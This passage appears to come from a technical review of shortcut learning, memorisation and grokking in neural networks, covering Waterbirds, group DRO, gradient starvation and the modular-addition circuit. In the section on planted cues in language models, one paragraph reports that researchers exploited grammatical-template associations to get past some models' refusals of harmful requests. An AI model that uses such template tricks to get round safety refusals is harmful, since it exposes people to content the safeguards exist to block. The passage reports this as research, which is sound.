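| 10% (chance) | 31 / 7 | 5 / 83 | 0 / 100 |
| 50% | 15 / 56 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 100 |
| 75% | 9 / 75 | 0 / 99 | 0 / 100 |
| 100% | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Early training with an unreliable texture clearly reduced reliance on it, but one epoch of fine-tuning undid most of the benefit. This isn't surprising, because if texture is nearly always right in the new data, using the object as well barely lowers the loss. The networks were also poor at recognising the objects to begin with (31% correct, where guessing gives 10%), so their alternative to texture was already weak. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, a small convolutional network first trained on textures that matched the label 25% of the time still classified 63% of conflicting images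 correctly after one epoch of fine-tuning.

Park and colleagues also blurred or otherwise degraded the early images while keeping the texture perfectly reliable. This didn't help, because a cue can remain detectable in a degraded image and stays useful to the network until it stops predicting the label.

### Planted cues in language models

Grammar can serve as a cue to a text's topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 language models on synthetic data that paired particular topics with particular grammatical templates (sequences of parts of speech). The models did worse on questions that put a familiar topic into another topic's template.

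The same association can make a model answer nonsensical questions. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a template, so a model that associates this template with geography might answer "France" to both. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of such associations in GPT-4o, and used them to get around some models' refusals of harmful requests. Training OLMo-2 on synthetic data supports a causal claim about that model, but the evidence for GPT-4o is only behavioural because outsiders can't vary its training data.

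Cues can also appear in written reasoning. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps are 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One model had every previous step in its context. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a separate context and returned only the answer.

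Both models were almost perfect on expressions whose records were no longer than those in training. On longer ones, the accuracy of the model with the full record fell sharply, while the recursive model stayed accurate until some individual subproblems were longer than any in its training data. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts in the surrounding text. For example, in the training data, the value returned by an inner step may always equal the final answer. The model with the full record can learn to copy this value, but the recursive model's input doesn't include it.

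Failure on long records is by itself weak evidence for this explanation, because transformers often do poorly on inputs longer than those in training, whatever rule they have learned. A better test is to change the text around a subproblem without changing that text's length. If the answer depends only on the subproblem, it should stay the same.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which 56 images out of 4,795 hardly count. Sagawa and colleagues tried to fix this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It divides the training data into groups $g$, here the four combinations of bird and background, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

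$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and multiplies each group's parameter updates by its weight. A rule that uses only the background does badly under this objective because its loss on waterbirds on land is high.

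The method works less well when the network can memorise its training data. If the loss on every training example is close to zero, the worst group's loss is too, and there is nothing left to improve under the new objective. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training after one epoch. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the cue. Its 162,770 training images include 1,387 of blond men.

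| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brings no improvement under the usual settings. This is true of CelebA, but on Waterbirds their figures show a gain of 17 points. Their results do support their main argument, that the method works much better when the network can't memorise. Limiting memorisation in ordinary training had the opposite effect, because the network could no longer store the exceptions, so it fitted the majority and got more of the exceptions wrong.

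With all settings tuned, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Some loss is unavoidable on a test where the background matches the label 95% of the time, since a classifier that ignores the background gives up useful information.

For language inference, the cue was a negation word in the hypothesis, which correlates with the label *contradiction*. Group DRO raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 66% to 78%, while showing the rare groups more often resulted in 65%. On Waterbirds, this simpler method had worked nearly as well as group DRO, with 88.0% on the worst group.

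### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the trained network's last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. They fitted the new layer to a small set of held-out images in which all groups were equally common, and kept the rest of the network fixed.

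| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (MNLI) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds, this is slightly higher than group DRO's 91.4%. The new layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so those features must have contained enough information about the bird.

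Another test points the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues put the test birds on plain grey, which removes the cue without any retraining. A network trained with 95% matching backgrounds got 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network that had never seen a mismatched bird in training got 38.4% and 94%. For comparison, one trained on balanced backgrounds got 94.7% on grey. They also found that the score for a class is roughly a sum,

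$$s(\text{image}) \approx s(\text{bird}) + s(\text{background}),$$

so the network errs when a strong background score outweighs a correct but weaker bird score.

These networks had trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may have learned the relevant features there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the cue, and the bottom half was a harder picture that determined the label. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group of images whose halves disagreed. Training a new last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed a coat or a dress. If it showed a car or a truck, this worked only when the networks' original training data had included some exceptions to the cue.

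Hermann and Lampinen could decode many features from networks with random parameters, so a new layer might succeed even if training had taught the network nothing about coats. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a further baseline and report that the trained networks do represent the harder feature in a non-trivial way.

Park and colleagues found the same effect in reverse. They froze the features of pretrained image networks and trained only a new classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures. When texture matched the object at chance level in the training data, the classifiers got 57% of images with conflicting textures right, compared with 11% when texture always matched. Because the features were identical, this difference came only from the classifier's training data.

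Reliance on a shortcut does not always come mainly from the last layer. When only that layer was retrained on stylised images, ResNet-50's use of shape rose from 21% to 34% of images where shape and texture conflict, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on such images. Retraining the last layer also requires features that separate the cue from the intended evidence. If one unit responds to both feathers and water, for example, no change to its weight can keep the influence of feathers and remove that of water. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) examined individual units in convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that this separation was only partial and varied between architectures.

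### Rewriting the training examples

Researchers can also break a correlation in the data itself, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did by adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used a method that doesn't require knowing the cue beforehand. They asked crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment, and to change the labels of SNLI pairs with similarly small edits.

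Suppose "horror" occurs mostly in negative reviews. Each of these reviews is now paired with a positive version that still contains "horror", so the word does not predict the label within the pairs. The same is true of every other word the workers did not change, so these words meet the standard of *Competency Problems*.

Models trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Models trained on both sets did well on both, and nearly as well on each as models trained on that set alone.

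The argument doesn't apply to the words that the workers changed. If workers often reverse a review by inserting "not" or replacing "great" with "terrible", these words become even stronger cues, and a model can learn the workers' habits instead of the task. Good results on other edited reviews can't rule this out, because those reviews reflect the same habits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on edited SNLI examples generalised to other language inference datasets no better than models trained on the same number of unedited examples.

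### Several cues at once

Most of these experiments plant one cue and then remove it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, planted two. In their UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. Methods given information about only one of these cues reduced the network's reliance on that cue but often increased its reliance on the other. This follows from the training objective, because balancing the background makes it useless for predicting the label, while the second object predicts the label as well as before and is easier to use than the car.

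They also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding such a watermark to other pictures made nearly all the models they tested more likely to predict "carton". A method that needs a list of cues could not have removed this one before someone discovered it.

Measures of availability can miss cues too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that if a network learns one shortcut very quickly, the paper's measure doesn't detect another that the network learns later.

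### Group labels and tuning

Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels but, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, still requires a balanced set that the cue doesn't affect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods when data was scarce and groups were very uneven. They conclude that dependence on group labels hinders many methods in practice, because labelling by hand is often infeasible and an automatic tool they tested had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than the others.

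Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. However, choosing the labels still required someone to suspect that gender, or something closely related to it, was the cue.

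Tuning uses group information as well. Researchers normally try several settings and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and Delzer and Bender found this choice unreliable when the rare groups have few validation examples. Waterbirds avoids the problem because Sagawa and colleagues balanced its validation set on purpose. Had they kept the training proportions, a validation set a quarter the size of the training set would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land. With a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error would be

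$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{14}} \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 points, which is larger than most differences between competing methods.

Some methods avoid group labels but get similar information another way. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted simple shortcuts in small reasoning tasks. In one task, the model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. Their method gives less weight to training examples that push the parameters in a different direction than a validation set does. However, all 500 validation examples follow the true rule, so whoever assembled them already had to know which rule was right.

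Their figures for ordinary training are also hard to interpret. They report 68.8% accuracy and 19.4% "robustness" on a test they describe as half consistent with the shortcut and half contrary to it. If the 19.4% were accuracy on the contrary half, accuracy on the other half would be 118%, which is impossible. So either robustness means something else or the halves were not equal, and the size of any improvement in robustness is uncertain.

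## Theory of why training favours shortcuts or memorises

Hermann and colleagues found that networks can depend more on a larger feature than on a more reliable one. A model with only two weights behaves similarly and is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two features and two weights

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results into a score $s$, and answers according to the score's sign. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the intended feature always equals $y$, and the cue always equals $3y$. Both features predict the label perfectly, and the cue is simply larger. Training starts with both weights at zero and minimises the loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the weight of feature $x_i$ by

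$$\Delta w_i = \eta \times \frac{1}{1+e^{ys}} \times y x_i.$$

The last factor is 1 for the intended feature and 3 for the cue, and the others are the same for both, so the cue's weight is always three times as large. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its value, so the cue contributes nine times as much. If the cue is reversed at test, its contribution becomes −9 times that of the intended feature, and every answer is wrong even though the intended feature still indicates the right one.

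The middle factor is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. With a learning rate of 0.1, this probability shrinks as the model fits the data, and the steps shrink with it.

| Steps taken | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of cue | Probability of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 4.13 | 0.01 |

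After 100 steps, learning is about 50 times slower than at the start. Without the cue, the intended feature's weight would have reached 2.19 by then instead of 0.46. More training wouldn't change the ratio between the weights, because both features indicate the same label in every example, so the data contains no evidence against the cue.

### Simplicity bias

Training can also favour a cue because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one, because a single threshold separates the classes. In a "three-slab" feature, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, so one threshold isn't enough.

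They studied data with one linear feature and one three-slab feature, both perfectly predictive, plus random noise. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to classify new examples almost perfectly, relying almost entirely on the linear feature. Its weights on the three-slab feature hardly move from their starting values. The proof covers only this artificial data and a network whose output weights stay fixed.

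In experiments with larger networks, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of either the simplest feature or all the complex features among the test examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

This preference can lower accuracy on an ordinary test as well. In one experiment, the linear feature allowed 95% accuracy and several seven-slab features allowed 100%. Networks trained on the seven-slab features alone reached 100%, but when the linear feature was also present, they used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on the test. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong.

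Counting linear pieces works for artificial data, but it is hard to apply to a photograph or a sentence. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition that researchers can test on real images. Under this definition, a network has a simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space. They proved that networks with one hidden layer have this bias when trained on linearly separable data, and found it in models trained on Waterbirds. However, the definition doesn't predict which features will be simple for a given network. That depends on what the network has already learned. Warstadt and colleagues found that, with enough pretraining, RoBERTa switched from favouring surface features to favouring linguistic ones.

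### Gradient starvation

The shrinking gradient in the two-weight example has its own line of research. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the network's response to another feature at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

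$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second.

They proved that this happens in a task with two classes when feature 1 is stronger and the two features are slightly coupled, so that learning one affects the other. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is an approximation for extremely wide networks, whose features barely change during training. They also define a "feature" as a direction calculated from the whole training set. By this definition, the intended feature and the cue in the two-weight example would count as one feature, because they always occur together.

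In a demonstration with points on a plane, a slight shift allowed a straight line to separate the classes. A network with 500 hidden units then used only the horizontal position, although a curved boundary would have left a wider gap between the classes. Longer training and a different optimiser made no difference. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, produced a curved boundary. This penalty would not help in the two-weight example, because its gradient also has the ratio 1 to 3.

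### When the training data contains exceptions

Most real cues sometimes fail in training, and in the two-weight example a single exception should be enough to make the classifier ignore the cue. When a linear model can fit all its training data, long training with this loss brings it close to the *max-margin classifier*. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. In the two-weight example, the only requirement so far is $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that meet it are 0.1 and 0.3. An example with the cue reversed adds the requirement $w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$. The smallest weights that meet both are 1 and 0, so the cue no longer affects the score.

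Waterbirds has 240 such exceptions in its training set, and networks still rely on the background. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two causes of such reliance by studying tasks that should be easy, where the intended feature always determines the label and the cue takes only two values.

One is that real examples differ in difficulty. A linear classifier needs larger weights to fit a large set of images than a small one, probably because a large set contains more hard cases. It can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for the majority and fitting only the few exceptions with the intended features. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything, in both cases without the cue. For a cue with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan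 and colleagues proved that its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example that only just reached a score of 1. If $r$ is close to 1, the cue's weight must be close to zero. The proof relies on the observation that the weights grow with the amount of data, but doesn't explain why they do.

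The other cause is that training stops too early. At the start, every example has an equal pull on the weights, so a cue that is right with probability $p$ gains weight in proportion to $2p-1$. Later examples could correct this, but by then the gradients have shrunk. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, after training for a time $t$, the cue's contribution relative to that of the intended feature is at most a constant times

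$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

Because a logarithm grows very slowly, the ratio of the cue's influence to the intended feature's falls slowly. For two features of equal size and a cue that is right 95% of the time, the equations give a ratio of 0.24 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.11 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. A cue with a quarter of the intended feature's influence can't by itself reverse an answer unless the intended feature is weak in that example.

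To show that this also happens in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a balanced image set and copied the images whose cue matched the label until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying images doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin, but the networks still relied more on the cue, so the cause had to be the changed proportions.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a model trained on data with a perfectly reliable feature and an enlarged but unreliable cue. The model used the cue for most examples and overfitted the exceptions. Its training loss was near zero, so it had not got stuck partway through training. The paper attributes the result to the preference for large margins.

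### Why larger models can do worse on rare groups

A model with more parameters than it needs to fit the data can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA and gave rare groups more weight in the loss. The narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of over 60%, although their average error was lower. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

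Sagawa and colleagues explain that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorisation. In one of their artificial datasets, the cue is wrong on 10% of the 3,000 examples, so a model that follows it has to memorise 300. The intended features are noisy, and a rule that averages them is wrong about 16% of the time, which leaves roughly 480 examples to memorise. Following the cue therefore requires less memorisation. If the cue were wrong half the time, a model that followed it would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and using the intended features would require less memorisation. In line with this, the researchers found that increasing model size no longer reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group when the groups were balanced.

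They proved a version of this for linear models with many extra noise inputs, which the model can use to memorise training examples. The max-margin classifier then gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Given unlimited data, a model without the noise inputs gets less than a quarter of that group wrong. The theorem requires at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, whereas Waterbirds has 1 in 20.

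The same theory explains why giving rare groups more weight stops working in large models. Once a linear model can fit every example, the weights in the loss no longer affect which max-margin classifier it approaches. Discarding examples from the large groups does change the classifier, because one that uses the intended features can then fit the remaining data with a smaller parameter norm. On CelebA, a large network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

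### A proof for a network that learns its features

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network whose features change during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates a network in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Each input is a string of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR, function), and neither value is informative by itself. The third value is the cue, which disagrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

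The network has two layers, and training adjusts both. The proof follows the size of each feature through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the cue's weight in each hidden unit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The cue then grows exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but from a much smaller start, because the network has to find the right combination of two inputs.
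3. The cue soon classifies most examples correctly with a large margin. This shrinks the gradients and almost stops the growth of the XOR feature.

As $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when the network gets enough examples that it would learn XOR if the cue were absent. The network sees new examples at every step, so it cannot be memorising the exceptions.

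The theorem applies only if exceptions become rarer as $d$ grows, faster than $1/\log d$. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of a single hidden unit. In that analysis, the cue's growth stops when the margin reaches $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, and the XOR feature then grows at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

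This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. The XOR feature eventually overtakes the cue in both cases, but needs more than four times as long with 1% exceptions.

In the simulations where the network did learn XOR, some hidden units used XOR and others still used the cue. This would help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues could repair a network by retraining its last layer, since retraining can give more weight to the units that use the intended feature.

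### Random labels and shared patterns

The random-label experiments, in which standard networks memorised a whole training set, show that training can reach more than a small set of simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that a network restricted to such a set would fail to fit random labels. The experiments therefore rule out the easy explanation that networks usually generalise because training restricts them in this way, however many parameters they have. According to *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), fitting random labels takes only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

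Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise and found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before memorising. Suitably tuned dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made noise harder to fit but did not hurt generalisation on real data. They conclude that capacity alone is unlikely to explain how well a network generalises, because the training data also affects how much it memorises.

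The two-weight example suggests why networks learn shared patterns first. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and each also has a feature of its own. On the first step, the gradient for a feature that all the examples share is 10,000 times the gradient for an equally large feature that occurs only once. After 100 steps, an ordinary example has a gradient factor of 0.01, while a rare example with the cue reversed has one of 0.98. The network now learns mostly from these exceptions, and it can memorise them if each has enough distinctive detail.

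The tendency to learn shared patterns first therefore helps a network generalise when the pattern is the intended rule, but produces a shortcut when the pattern is a cue. Networks don't always learn in this order. Small transformers that show "grokking" memorise their training examples first and find a general rule much later.

### When memorising improves accuracy

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorisation can be necessary for the best possible accuracy. He counts a training example's label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to do so if that example were left out. His argument concerns long-tailed data, where many kinds of example are individually rare but together make up a large part of the data.

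Take a kind of example that occurs exactly once in the training data. The best learner gets this kind right, since it has seen the label. Another learner that gets it wrong will make the same mistake whenever the kind comes up again. Let $\tau_1$ be the expected frequency of a kind that has occurred once, and $m_1$ the expected number of such training examples that the learner gets wrong. Then

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 m_1.$$

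Feldman's full inequality adds similar terms for kinds that occur twice, three times and so on.

For example, suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs is drawn from a source that includes 1,000 rare kinds of bird, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. About 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once. A model that gets all 368 kinds wrong on new photographs has an error at least 3.7 percentage points above the lowest possible. If the training set also contains 1,000 one-off photographs of kinds that will never appear again, fitting those gains nothing. But as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes, useful rare examples look the same during training as poor-quality or mislabelled ones. The learner therefore has to fit all the single examples to benefit from the useful ones.

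The inequality shows only that the model should fit these examples. Fitting one counts as memorising its label only if the model couldn't have learned to predict that label from the rest of the data. A waterbird in a forest is rare in the Waterbirds dataset, but a model can classify the bird by the features it shares with other waterbirds, so Feldman's argument gives no reason to memorise its label. The argument also assumes that the test data comes from the same source as the training data.

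Feldman and Zhang found support for the theory in image classification, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that both studies supported the theory, but that too many wrong labels can make memorisation harmful. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

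### What carries over to large transformers

None of these proofs about shortcuts covers a large transformer. But the gradient also shrinks in language models, because they train with the same kind of loss. When a model already gives the correct next token a probability of 99%, that token has little further effect on the parameters, whether the model used a cue or the intended rule.

The exact ratios don't carry over to transformers, which developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step for the typical size of its gradient. With Adam, both weights in the two-weight example would grow at about the same rate, so the contributions would be 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 9, but a reversed cue would still make every answer wrong.

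The max-margin results apply to linear models that fit all their training data. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset can come close to this, but pretraining usually doesn't, because there is far more text than the model can store. LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting is closer to pretraining because the examples are always new, although their network is tiny and starts from random weights.

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the harm from increasing model size depended on how rare the exceptions were and how noisy the intended features were compared with the cue, so their result does not mean that larger language models always rely more on shortcuts. GPT-4o and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better on HANS than BERT, though they also had far more pretraining, which can supply features that make the intended rule easier to learn. Sagawa and colleagues also cite studies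 in which larger models coped better with some changes in the data.

Feldman's inequality doesn't depend on the type of model, so it applies to transformers wherever its assumptions about the data hold. A language model can't infer a little-known person's birthplace from general rules, so if the training text mentions it once, the model has to store that fact, though not necessarily the exact wording, to answer a question about it.

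## Small networks trained on problems with a known algorithm

Arithmetic and simple logic problems have known algorithms, so researchers can train a small network on one of these problems, examine its internal computation, and check whether it carries out a known algorithm or does something else. For tasks such as recognising birds or judging whether one sentence implies another, nobody can write down the general solution, so researchers don't know what it would look like inside a network.

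### A table with 12,769 entries

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 60 + 70 gives 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113. There are 12,769 (113<sup>2</sup>) pairs to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

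A lookup table of the training pairs gets all of them right but can only guess on the test pairs, where it gets about 1 in 113 right (0.9%). A table that also treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as the same would get about 30% of the test pairs right, because that many have their mirror image in the training data. A network needs a rule for addition to get them all right. The number of possible pairs is finite, so researchers can also test every one, which they cannot do for language inference.

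### Grokking

In *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), small transformers learned tables of this kind, but they fitted the training examples long before they could predict the rest of the table. A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted its training examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the ratio of the time needed to fit the test data to the time needed to fit the training data, which is roughly 1,000 here.

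The delay depends on having little training data. For a table of combined permutations, with 25% to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the data increased the time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together, so *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of its table for training.

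Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ with a modulus of 97. The networks memorised their training data perfectly, but none generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table to train on. This failure could not be detected from the training scores. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) examines the opposite case, a network that is unable to memorise. If such a network can't represent an operation, it can't fit the training data either, so the failure is visible at once in its training score.

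### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds after it has grokked. It places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, and this one has four steps:

1. The network turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so going up by 113 brings the point back to where it started.
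2. The attention layer and the layer after it combine the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ into those of $a+b$, using the identity
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This has its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these values for five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

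Step 4 widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one. With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. With five equally weighted frequencies, the scores are 5 and about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores poorly at another.

Periodic patterns in the weights suggested this algorithm, but they could have been present without affecting the answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed or replaced parts of the computation, a method called ablation. The final layer uses ten directions in the activity of the network's 512 hidden units, one sine and one cosine for each of five frequencies.

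| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73. Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than this, while removing everything else slightly improves its performance. This is strong evidence that the network uses this algorithm.

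### The circuit forms before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network used them at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only these frequencies in the output, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only these frequencies. A network that has memorised the pairs hardly depends on these frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low.

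In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, its training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was shifting from recall to the circuit, even on pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the rest of the memorised solution.

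So a sudden change in test accuracy can come from a gradual change inside the network. For thousands of epochs, the network would have looked like a pure memoriser on an ordinary test, even though much of a general solution was in place. However, nobody could have calculated these measures during training, because they use frequencies found in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes progress measures in general as working backwards from a trained network. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when test accuracy will jump.

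### Why the general circuit replaces the memorised one

Once a network fits its training data, a new circuit can do little to improve the fit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network still changes because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. On their account, training finds the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn, then shifts towards the general circuit because it is more efficient.

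The amount of data determines which circuit has the smaller weight decay penalty. As a simplified example, suppose a memorising circuit needs one weight of size $m$ for each of $D$ training pairs, and a general circuit needs $K$ weights of the same size however many pairs there are. The penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which is $Dm^2$ for the memorising circuit and $Km^2$ for the general one. The general circuit therefore has the smaller penalty once $D$ exceeds $K$. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it doesn't change this critical dataset size.

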